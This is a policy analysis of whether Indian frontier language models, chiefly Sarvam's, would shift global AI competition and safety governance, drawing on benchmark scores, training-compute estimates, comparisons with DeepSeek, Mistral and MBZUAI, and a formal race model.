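# Whether Indian frontier AI models would change global AI competition and safety governance

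## The question and where Indian models stand

India is one of the few countries where companies and universities train large language models from scratch. These models power chatbots and coding assistants. The central government supports the work through the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs. The mission funds computing power, models, data and safety projects. No Indian model yet ranks among the most capable in the world, as MeitY has acknowledged. But in July 2026 Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company, announced that it was training a model to compete with the leading American systems.

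If an Indian developer reached or came near that level, what would change outside India? The leading AI developers might gain a new competitor, which would give them another reason to hurry. India might also gain influence in international negotiations on AI safety, since other governments would want any agreement to cover its developers. Or little might change, because the leading developers would not alter their plans in response and diplomats already deal with India for other reasons. These answers are compatible, since an Indian model could strengthen India's position in negotiations without affecting how fast OpenAI works.

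### Terms and cases

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in the world at a given date. The date matters because the best models change quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the capability index of Epoch AI, a research group, for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead lasted a little over three months. A developer that builds an excellent model and doesn't improve it can therefore be far from the frontier a year later.

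An AI race is competition in which developers or states speed up, or take fewer precautions, because they fear a rival will get ahead. Commercial rivalry counts as a race only if that fear changes what the competitors do. A party to a race is a developer or state whose progress changes how the leaders act. Customers, suppliers and distant followers are not parties, so India could have a large AI industry and still be outside the race.

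Safety governance means the laws, agreements, institutions and company practices meant to prevent serious harm from AI. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary of national policy, lists misinformation, cyberattacks, bias, misuse of personal data, market concentration, loss of control over AI systems and threats to critical infrastructure. Some of these harms, such as bias, arise with quite modest models. Cyberattacks and loss of control depend much more on the model's capability, so they matter most to a question about the frontier.

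Arguments about "Indian frontier AI" often leave open how good the imagined models would be. Three cases keep the possibilities apart:

- In the **leading case**, an Indian developer is within about six months of the world's best models.
- In the **follower case**, an Indian developer has general-purpose models one to two years behind the best.
- On the **present path**, Indian developers go on building smaller models, mainly for Indian languages and applications.

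These rough divisions are this reference's own. A developer nine months behind would fall between the leading and follower cases. The present path differs from the other two in aim as well as distance, since a company that builds voice agents for banks may not want to catch up.

### Who builds models in India

MeitY has shortlisted 12 teams to build foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt to particular uses. It chose Sarvam first, in April 2025, and added Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI a month later. It added more teams in September 2025, including BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. More startups have received subsidised computing than were shortlisted. Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, reports that Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar put the number at about 20, each with a 40 per cent discount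 on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models.

| Developer | Model | Size in parameters | Date and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Sarvam-105B | 105 billion, of which 10.3 billion active | Announced February 2026, upgraded November 2026 |
| Sarvam | Sarvam-30B | 32 billion, of which 2.4 billion active | Announced February 2026 |
| Sarvam | Unnamed | Over 1 trillion | Announced July 2026, due within six months |
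| BharatGen | Param2 | 17 billion | Shown February 2026 |
| Chariot | Chariot-1, for text and for speech | Not stated at launch | Launched November 2026 |
| Soket | Planned language model | 120 billion | Plan of May 2025 |
| Gnani | Planned speech model | 14 billion | Plan of May 2025 |

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Both of Sarvam's released models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only a small part of the network. The active parameters are those used to process a given piece, and their number largely determines what the model costs to train and run.

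More is public about Sarvam than about the other developers. Vivek Raghavan and Kumar founded it in August 2023, and it built its early model, Sarvam-M, on Mistral Small, a French model. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the company trained these two later models from scratch, entirely in India, on computing power from the IndiaAI Mission. The larger model learned from 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code, web text, mathematics and specialised material, with a substantial share in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. Sarvam then trained it further on worked examples, including some for safety, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. The model is open-weight, meaning that Sarvam published its weights and anyone can download and run it.

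Funding for Indian frontier models is modest and mostly recent. Sarvam raised about $41 million in 2023. For its June 2026 round, *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, while *Sarvam's Vivek Raghavan on why sovereign AI is no longer optional* (Business Today, 2026) reports $300 million. *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026) cites the data firm Tracxn, which counted $345 million for Sarvam in 2026 up to late October, out of $399 million for all startups building AI for Indian languages. By that count, Sarvam received nearly all the private money in its field, and the prospects of an Indian frontier model depend heavily on the company.

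The state's contribution was smaller. Faisal reports a subsidy of ₹98.68 crore, roughly $11 million, to use 4,096 Nvidia H100 processors. Kumar has said the money went to the cloud providers and none of it directly to Sarvam. If the subsidy was the 40 per cent discount, the full computing bill would have been about $27 million. The subsidised access ended in March 2026.

On November 22, 2026, Sarvam released new weights for its 105-billion-parameter model under the name Sarvam-105B-1711. The model is the same size as before, and a compressed version fits on a single high-end graphics card. In Sarvam's internal tests, the average over eight tests of conversational agents rose from 42.6 to 73.9, and the score for Indian languages rose from 30.1 to 79.1, according to 葉 (2026), in *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行*, a Taiwanese news report. Such a large gain without a larger model suggests that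 the February version had much unused potential in the tasks tested, which were following instructions and calling other software. The gain is weaker evidence of a general advance, because Sarvam picked the tests.

MeitY announced Chariot-1, the newest entry, in late November 2026. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes its maker, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, as one of the first four teams the mission selected. No company of that name was among the four in 2025, so one of them has presumably changed its name. Chariot trained a language model and a speech model from scratch, and most of its reported innovations concern efficiency. A shared alphabet of 350 letters replaces 1,012 characters across 12 Indian scripts. With it, the same Indian text takes up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than with OpenAI's system, and a model trained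 with the same computing power performs 5 to 8 per cent better in Indian languages. Another method trains three sizes of model together, for use on anything from data centres to phones. These are real improvements for a developer on the present path, but they would help a more ambitious one only slightly.

Much of Sarvam's business follows the same path. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) describes a strategy that makes localisation and deployment part of the product. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November, Raghavan argued for voice-based AI in Indian languages (*Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony*, Business Standard, 2026). That month the company released Prism, a model built on Sarvam-105B that makes business decisions in 44 milliseconds (*Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time*, Free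 Press Journal). It also opened a hosting service with eight models, six of them Chinese.

The exception is the plan for a far larger model. Kumar told Sarvam's first developer conference in July 2026 that the company was training a model of more than a trillion parameters from scratch in India. He said it should be competitive in coding, cybersecurity, simulation and scientific research, and would arrive within six months, or by about the end of January 2027. Kanchwala, in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*, adds that Devendra Singh Chaplot, formerly of the French developer Mistral, had joined as an adviser on frontier models. In late November, Sarvam AI's product documentation, *Sarvam-105B*, still presented the older model as the flagship. Kumar said that month that Sarvam would release models for vision, speech and small devices in the next two weeks.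 The trillion-parameter model was still unreleased, but the six months had not yet passed.

### The distance in test scores

The most useful independent measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers and averages the results. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* page lists no score on the current version of the index, so Sarvam cannot be compared directly with the leaders of December 2026. The nearest substitute is from the spring.

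*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), published by Artificial Analysis on April 2, reports that Sarvam-105B scored 18 on the company's Intelligence Index. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led version 4.0 of the index with 51 when it was introduced earlier in the year. Sarvam-105B also trailed open-weight models of about its own size: Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air scored 23, Mistral Small 4 scored 27 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 33. Two of those three had been out since the summer of 2025, and neither was at the frontier even then. gpt-oss-120B scored highest of the three even though, by OpenAI's published specification, it uses about 5.1 billion active parameters per token, half as many as Sarvam-105B.

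Sarvam-105B beats GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of 14 of Sarvam's own tests, published in its release post, but scores five points lower on the independent index. The choice of tests explains much of this difference. Sarvam's list has many competition mathematics and exam-style questions, on which most recent models do well, while the index includes tasks on which Sarvam-105B did very badly. It completed 1.5 per cent of the tasks on a hard test of command-line work, against 20.5 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air. On another test, which penalises wrong answers and lets a model decline to answer, it scored −60 because it guessed when it should have abstained. It slightly outperformed GLM-4.5-Air on some tasks that involve planning and using tools.

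The same pattern appears against a leader. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* sets Sarvam-105B beside GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, three months before the Sarvam weights came out:

| Test | Subject | Sarvam-105B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96.7 (with tools) | 100.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | Harder competition mathematics | 85.8 | 99.4 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 78.7 | 92.4 |
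| BrowseComp | Finding facts on the web | 49.5 | 65.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 45.0 | 80.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 11.2 | 34.5 |

The gap nearly closes in competition mathematics and is widest in software work and expert questions. A developer can use its models to speed up its own research only if they are good at software work, so this weakness matters more for a race than the average gap would suggest.

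Sarvam has been fairly open about which models it compares its own with. In March 2026 it chose four larger models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, in versions released in spring 2025, and called them previous-generation models. Two of the four were the cheaper, lighter options in their makers' ranges. The comparison for the November upgrade was with a current model, but again a light one, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is a low-cost model for high-volume use. A post on X cited by Kanchwala gives Sarvam's model 73.9 on the eight agent tests, Google's 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 66.3. The 73.9 matches the result of Sarvam's internal testing, so the post is not an outside check. Sarvam charges less than a fifth of Google's price, which may well matter more to its customers than a difference of 0.1 points.

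On the tests that Sarvam selected, its March 2026 model was close to a year behind second-tier foreign models, which would place it somewhere in the follower case. Independent scores suggest a longer lag. OpenAI has meanwhile moved on to its GPT-6 generation, while Sarvam has refined a model of the same size. Sarvam-105B seems to fit the present path overall, though it reaches the follower case in mathematics and a few other skills.

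An index of this kind leaves out much of what Indian developers are trying to do. Version 4.0 tested only in English. Sarvam built its own test by translating 110 prompts into 22 Indian languages, in both native script and Roman letters, and its larger model won 90 per cent of the head-to-head comparisons. Google's Gemini 3 judged the comparisons and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 wrote the reference answers, so the result depends on how well foreign models know languages such as Santali and Manipuri. Even so, a model that scores 18 on the index can be the best one available to a farmer in Odisha. The index is also of limited use for safety governance, because an average over office tasks, coding and science questions gives only indirect evidence of whether a model could help someone attack a power grid.

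### The distance in training compute

The other measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often keep the number secret, but for an open-weight model anyone can estimate it with a standard rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six has a simple origin. When a model processes a token, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more operations. The model card from Sarvam AI gives 10.3 billion active parameters, and the training run used 12 trillion tokens:

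6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-4, which finished training in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual outside estimate, or 28 times as much as Sarvam-105B. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP, about 13 times what Sarvam-105B used. The companies that lead in December 2026 do not publish training compute for their newest models. A rough outside estimate for Grok 4, which the American developer xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 670 times Sarvam-105B's figure. Since Grok 4 is well over a year old, the ratio for today's leading models is probably larger.

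The gap in test scores is smaller than a compute ratio of several hundred suggests, because developers get more from each operation every year through better data, better designs and learning from the outputs of existing models. Sarvam-105B has a reported score of 90.6 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, while GPT-4 scored 86.4 at its release with 28 times the compute. Some of that improvement may come from training material that resembles the exam, but hardly all of it. A late entrant can therefore reach last year's level for a small fraction of what it cost then, but to reach this year's level it must match the leaders' efficiency or their budgets.

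The formula also counts only the first and longest stage of training, leaving out reinforcement learning, the production of artificial training data and failed experiments. Sarvam's hardware gives a sense of how large this omission could be. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the 4,096 subsidised processors could perform 7.4 × 10²³ operations in a little over five days, and Sarvam had subsidised access for far longer. Some of that time went into the 30-billion-parameter model, which by the same rule took about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and real training runs lose time to faults and inefficiency. Even so, the company's total compute was probably several times the headline estimate. The formula also omits the leaders' spending on experiments and reinforcement learning, so the correction does not obviously narrow the gap.

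Under the rule, Sarvam's trillion-parameter model would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, ten times as much as Sarvam-105B, if it keeps the present proportion of active parameters, about one in ten, and uses the same 12 trillion tokens. Training on twice as many tokens would take 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but only about one thirty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. Many models of that size activate a smaller share of their parameters, which would lower both figures. A well-trained model on this scale could plausibly put Sarvam in the follower case. The leading case would require an efficiency gain that no Indian developer has yet shown, or a much larger training run than assumed here.

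## When a new developer becomes a party to an AI race

A new developer becomes a party to an AI race when the leading developers change what they do in response to it. The most important responses are training their next models sooner, spending more on training, releasing models earlier than planned, and pressing their governments for new controls on the newcomer's country. The first three can leave less time for safety work, and the fourth can make agreements between states harder to reach. Even a very capable newcomer is not a party to the race if the leaders don't react to it.

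Timing alone cannot show that a leading developer is reacting to a newcomer. On January 21, 2025, the day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres. A plan of that size takes months to arrange, so it cannot have been a response to R1. Leading developers also seldom explain their schedules, so a real reaction may produce no public evidence. The best evidence is a statement from a leading developer that it is acting because of the newcomer, followed by the action.

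### Other ways for a country to matter

A country can be important to the AI industry without having a developer that is a party to an AI race. India is already a large market, and in November 2025 OpenAI began giving Indian users a free year of ChatGPT Go. OpenAI would have had the same reason to do this even if nobody in India trained models.

A large market does bring another kind of influence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but can still affect how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate about them. The study identifies frontier developers from outside estimates of training compute and a threshold based on California's Senate Bill 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This method suits a study of regulation but would miss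 some parties to a race. American developers reacted to DeepSeek, for example, although its V3 model took only about a thirtieth of that compute to train. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule applied earlier to Sarvam-105B.

Hosting data centres can bring a country under export controls without making it a party to the AI race. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face American curbs as transshipment routes, according to Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026). The curbs respond to concern about Chinese developers' access to advanced computing power, not about models made in Malaysia or Thailand.

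Supplying talent does not by itself make India a party to the race. Many Indian engineers help American developers move faster, but those developers are not speeding up because they fear Indian competition. A cheaper model is the hardest case to classify. If a newcomer's low price only leads the leading developers to cut their own prices, that is ordinary commerce. The newcomer affects the race when those developers also release a model sooner or enlarge a training run in response.

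### DeepSeek in January 2025

DeepSeek released V3, a general language model, in late December 2024, and few people outside the industry noticed. R1 followed on January 20, 2025, with an added stage of reinforcement learning that trained it to reason at length before answering. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of the time, and cost less to use.

A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote a post praising what R1 offered for its price. He promised "much better models", called it invigorating to have a new competitor, and added that "we will pull up some releases". Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025) reproduces the post. Evidence of a race effect is rarely this direct. The head of a leading developer said publicly that a newcomer's model would make his company release some models earlier.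 It is less clear whether OpenAI did so. It released o3-mini on January 31, but Altman had already announced on January 17 that it would arrive in a couple of weeks.

The shock went beyond OpenAI. Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) reports alarm at Meta and falling technology and energy stocks, while President Trump called the release a positive development and "a wakeup call for our industries". Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. This fall is weak evidence of a race, because investors seem to have feared that developers would need fewer chips, whereas developers in a spending race would buy more.

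OpenAI also reconsidered its policy on open weights. One reason it had given for keeping its models closed was that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own. By February 1, Altman was saying the company had been on the wrong side of history and needed a new open-source strategy, as AFP reported in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI published open-weight models that August. How much DeepSeek contributed to this change is debatable. An April Fortune article (2025) cited an expert, Rao, who didn't see an open OpenAI model as a big reaction to DeepSeek and compared it with Google's practice of offering both open and closed model families. But he thought OpenAI would lose influence if it ignored open-source developers.

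Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the clearest call for state controls. Days after R1 appeared, he wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made American controls on chip exports to China even more important than they had been a week before. He wanted the government to ban sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that it still allowed. He had argued for stronger controls some weeks earlier, so DeepSeek strengthened an existing campaign. He also had an interest in the outcome, because he ran a competitor to DeepSeek. The government began requiring licences for H20 sales to China in April 2025 but reversed course in July.

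Amodei argued that DeepSeek had changed nothing about AI spending. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier, so an equally good model should have cost a quarter to a third as much by January 2025. He also judged DeepSeek's V3 to be worse than the American models by a factor of about two. Together, these factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet without any breakthrough. DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million, and Amodei put Sonnet's at a few tens of millions, so V3 was on the trend at best. He expected American developers to adopt DeepSeek's methods and keep spending billions, because each saving makes a more capable model affordable.

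If that is right, DeepSeek affected the timing of releases and the politics of chips, but not training budgets by much. Amodei's figures are partly guesses, and an executive raising money for large training runs would be reluctant to admit that a cheap rival had upset his plans. Still, developers were already raising their budgets before R1. None of the reactions shows a developer skipping a safety test because of DeepSeek, though releasing a model earlier might well lead to that.

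### Mistral and the Emirati developers

France's Mistral, whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, has been building models since 2023. It opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and published the weights on October 29. The model has a trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Mistral reports that it trained the model from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors in its own European data centres.

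*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reports that the preview of Large 4 scored 38 on the Intelligence Index. This was the best result for any developer outside the United States and China, but it was behind open models from Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 per cent, level with the leading Chinese open model, GLM-5.3, but below the 60.9 per cent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mistral also reports that Large 4 scored 82 per cent, the highest of any model, on a test of reproducing and repairing real software flaws, though some leading closed models scored near zero because they refused the task.

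*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, calling the release "a pivotal moment in the global AI race". Companies often describe their own products this way, so the quote is not evidence that the release affected anyone else. Stock's account of his customers is more informative. He says banks, manufacturers and healthcare companies want assurance that nobody can cut off their access, which open weights provide. This gives Mistral a market even though its model is behind the best models.

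There seems to be no public evidence that Mistral Large 4 led an American developer to move faster, or that an American official asked for controls on France because of it. This is only weak evidence that the model had no effect, since its weights had been out for barely five weeks by early December. Mistral's earlier models might also have influenced developers or officials without anyone announcing it. But OpenAI responded to DeepSeek within a week.

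The Emirati developers belong to the state or depend on it. On September 3, 2026, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a family of six models. Combs (2026) reports in *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* that one can run on a watch. According to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), the university published the training data and code along with the weights. Other developers can therefore study how it built the models as well as use them. The largest model has 375 billion parameters and scored 47 on the Intelligence Index, 30 points above its predecessor. This score and Mistral's 38 may come from different versions of the index, so they cannot be used to rank the models.

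A rise of 30 points in one generation might worry a leading developer. The investor site 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free*, argues that the model puts pressure on the prices of closed American ones, but the article gives no example of a price cut, and a price cut alone would not be enough to make MBZUAI a party to the race. As with Mistral, there seems to be no record of a response from the leaders. Meanwhile, American companies have drawn closer to the Emirates. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) reported in July that G42, the state-owned technology group, had joined Nvidia's alliance for open and secure AI. Washington has restricted chip sales to the Emirates in the past, mainly out of concern that the chips or the technology would reach China.

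### What separates the cases

| | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Mistral, October 2026 | MBZUAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | 7 to 10 months by a competitor's estimate, less in reasoning | Well behind the best closed models in coding | Behind, by an unclear number of months |
| Weights | Open | Open | Open, with data and code |
| Price | Well below American models | At preview, over four times that of similar open models per task | Free to download |
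| American view of the country | Rival | Partner | Partner, with worries about China |
| Known reaction of the leaders | Promise of earlier releases, calls for chip controls | None found | None found |

Open weights cannot explain the difference, since all three developers published theirs. Open weights may have increased DeepSeek's effect, because anyone who doubted the claims about R1 could download the model and test it. Price is a better explanation, although K2 Horizon is free to download and still drew no known response. Users have to pay for the computing that runs a model, so free weights do not guarantee a cheap service.

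Distance from the frontier probably mattered more. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek matched it in reasoning, the skill the leading developers were then competing over. Amodei thought the moment unusually favourable to newcomers because training models to reason was a new method and the first gains required little spending. He expected the opportunity to close as the leaders spent more on it. A newcomer's chances therefore depend partly on arriving just after a change of method, which an Indian developer can't plan for.

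Rivalry between states accounts for a different part of the reaction. Altman's post was about a product and its price, and he could have written the same about a Canadian company. Amodei's essay was about the Chinese government. He wrote that he did not regard DeepSeek itself as an adversary, and described V3 as an expected point on a falling cost curve, significant because the first company to show the saving was Chinese. Commercial reactions seem to depend on capability and price, while demands for state controls seem to depend on how the leaders view the newcomer's country. Three cases are too few to prove this, and the European and Emirati models differ from DeepSeek's in distance from the frontier as well as nationality. No partner country has yet produced a model as close to the frontier as R1 was.

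DeepSeek was also closer to the leading developers in computing power than its training costs suggested. Amodei cited reports that it had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion, and guessed that the largest American developers had only two to three times as many. By comparison, Sarvam's subsidised cluster had 4,096 chips.

### An Indian developer in the three cases

On the present path, an Indian developer would not be a party to the race. Chariot's models and Sarvam's current ones compete on languages, speech and cost of use. American companies might respond by improving their models' Hindi or lowering prices in India, but this competition gives them no reason to train a frontier model sooner.

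The follower case would probably be much the same. Mistral Large 4 is the closest existing model to the trillion-parameter one Sarvam is training. It is similar in size, and Mistral trained it on a similar number of chips, though Mistral's were newer than Sarvam's subsidised ones. If that model caused no visible change in American plans, an Indian one of the same quality is unlikely to. It could still do well in India. Indian companies learned the value of assured access in June 2026, when an American directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone for nearly three weeks.

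A follower could affect the frontier without frightening the leaders into hurrying. If an Indian developer published a more efficient training method, the leaders could use it in their own much larger runs, as Amodei expected them to do with DeepSeek's methods. Their models would improve faster, which would matter for safety, but the Indian developer would only have supplied an idea, which would not make it a party to the race.

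In the leading case, an Indian developer would probably become a party to the race in the commercial sense. A model within six months of the best would be closer to the frontier than V3 was by Amodei's estimate. If it were also cheap and strong in coding, OpenAI or Google would have to consider it when timing their releases. Open weights would add to the pressure, while a closed model sold mainly to Indian government departments would exert less. However, the leaders already compete with each other, and the top place on Epoch AI's index changes hands often, so one more competitor could add little pressure.

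It is less certain that a leading Indian developer would provoke American controls. The two governments treat each other as partners in AI. Indian officials attended the June 2026 summit in Washington of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to build AI supply chains without China. *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that they raised their fear of an AI "kill switch" there, and that S. Krishnan, the head of MeitY, received an assurance that access, once provided, would continue. Jacob Helberg, an American official, described talks on a predictable framework for sharing frontier AI with India (Times of Oman, *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India*, 2026). Amodei also argues for controls as a way to keep democracies ahead, and by that reasoning an Indian developer near the frontier would be welcome.

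Partnership gives limited protection, though. The June directive covered all foreign nationals, including Indians. According to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), the presidential adviser David Sacks said that its purpose was to make Anthropic fix a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. India lost access even though no foreign developer's progress had prompted the directive. The Southeast Asian curbs also applied to countries with good relations with Washington. If an Indian developer published the weights of a model with dangerous cyber abilities, Chinese developers could download them too. American officials might then ask for conditions on India's chip imports, even if they didn't regard India as a rival. Mistral's release of Large 4 is weak evidence against this, because the model is strong in cybersecurity and seems to have prompted no such demand, but it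 is still some way behind the best closed models.

### China and Pakistan

India might also affect a race through its neighbours. It has a disputed border with China and has fought several wars with Pakistan, so either government might fear the military uses of a strong Indian model even if American developers ignored it.

The one relevant Chinese comment on Chariot-1 is calm. *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?* (Lan, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times on December 4, treats the models as a matter of industrial policy and doesn't describe them as a threat or propose a Chinese response. Lan Jianxue, who directs Asia-Pacific studies at the China Institute of International Studies, credits India with a complete process for training from scratch, a sensible focus on speech and languages, and cheap computing power for startups. But he says India's computing capacity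 is far behind that of China and the United States, and advises India to put more of its technology revenue into research.

This is one opinion article about a small model, and it can't show what Beijing would do in the leading case. China would have some reason to react. Chinese officials might count an Indian frontier developer as an addition to the American side, because Indian officials take part in Pax Silica. Chinese developers could also lose users, since even Sarvam's hosting service relies mostly on their models. But the effect might not be large, because Chinese developers are already chasing American companies that are ahead of any plausible Indian one. Fear of India would give them little extra reason to hurry unless the Indian developer overtook them.

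The evidence for Pakistan is even thinner. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026), a report on a Pakistani technology site, neutrally describes the 11-billion-parameter language model and its smaller versions as a step towards Indian self-reliance. There seems to be no public evidence of a response from Pakistan's government or armed forces. If they wanted to match an Indian model, the quickest way would be to download a Chinese one, since several open Chinese models are already better than anything India has released. Doing so could make a military crisis between the two countries more dangerous, but it would not make anyone train a frontier model sooner.

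### Other middle-sized countries

Success in India might also encourage other governments to fund their own models. Officials in Brazil or Indonesia could reason that if Sarvam built one with computing costs of perhaps $27 million, they could too. So far, there is no evidence that any government has started a model programme because India has one.

The known motives are different. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) lists national security, economic competitiveness, and language and culture, and traces all of them to a worry about depending on foreign companies. India's experience fits this. Sina's *美国AI禁令，震动印度* (2026), which retells a CNBC report, describes a national strategy of building applications on foreign models, which the June directive showed to be fragile. According to the journalist Rakshit Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*,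 the Indian government then began to plan infrastructure under domestic control to limit the damage from future restrictions. Officials were reacting to the risk of losing American models, not to a neighbour's progress. Programmes that start this way are meant to protect against losing access, and they become a race only if governments begin to fear one another's models.

A good Indian model could reduce the number of national AI projects. If its weights were open and it handled many languages well, a smaller country could adapt it for much less than it would cost to train a model from scratch. Joshi observes that more governments focus on building data centres and computing capacity than on developing or adapting models.

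Some of these countries already pool their resources. In February 2026 G42, MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras agreed to build an 8-exaflop supercomputer (8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) in India. It will be built with Emirati money and American chips, and Indian rules will govern its data. The Indian and Emirati governments formalised the arrangement in May, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited Abu Dhabi. The UAE would probably not pay for computers to train Indian models if it saw those models as a threat.

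## How one more competitor affects safety in a formal model of a race

None of the known reactions to DeepSeek shows a developer taking fewer precautions because of a newcomer. Research on that possibility is mostly theoretical and uses models in which each competitor pursues its own interests and expects the others to do the same. Several build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

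### The basic model

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions have no effect on the outcome, because only the winner finishes.

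A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e, the team's enmity, lies between 0 and 1. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. The leader would like to be completely safe, but the runner-up could then cut its own precautions and win. The leader therefore chooses the highest s at which the runner-up would rather lose:

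1. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it.
2. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s.
3. It prefers to lose if (1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's choice is therefore

s = min(1, Δ/e)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. A large lead makes the leader safer because the runner-up could not catch up even by taking great risks.

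Take e = 1 and two teams with capabilities 1.0 and 0.7. The lead is 0.3, so the leader chooses s = 0.3 and the risk is 0.7. The effect of a third team depends on its capability:

| Entrant's capability | Winner's lead | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No entrant | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The entrant at 0.4 does not change the risk, because the leader's closest rival is still the team at 0.7. An entrant with a capability between 0.7 and 1.3 raises the risk because it narrows the gap between the top two teams. An entrant above 1.3 lowers the risk because its lead is larger than the old leader's was.

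### Average risk with more teams

The usual claim that more competitors mean more danger is about averages. Armstrong and colleagues let each team draw its capability at random, with every value from 0 to µ equally likely. If µ is no greater than e, the average risk with n teams is

1 − µ/(e(n + 1))

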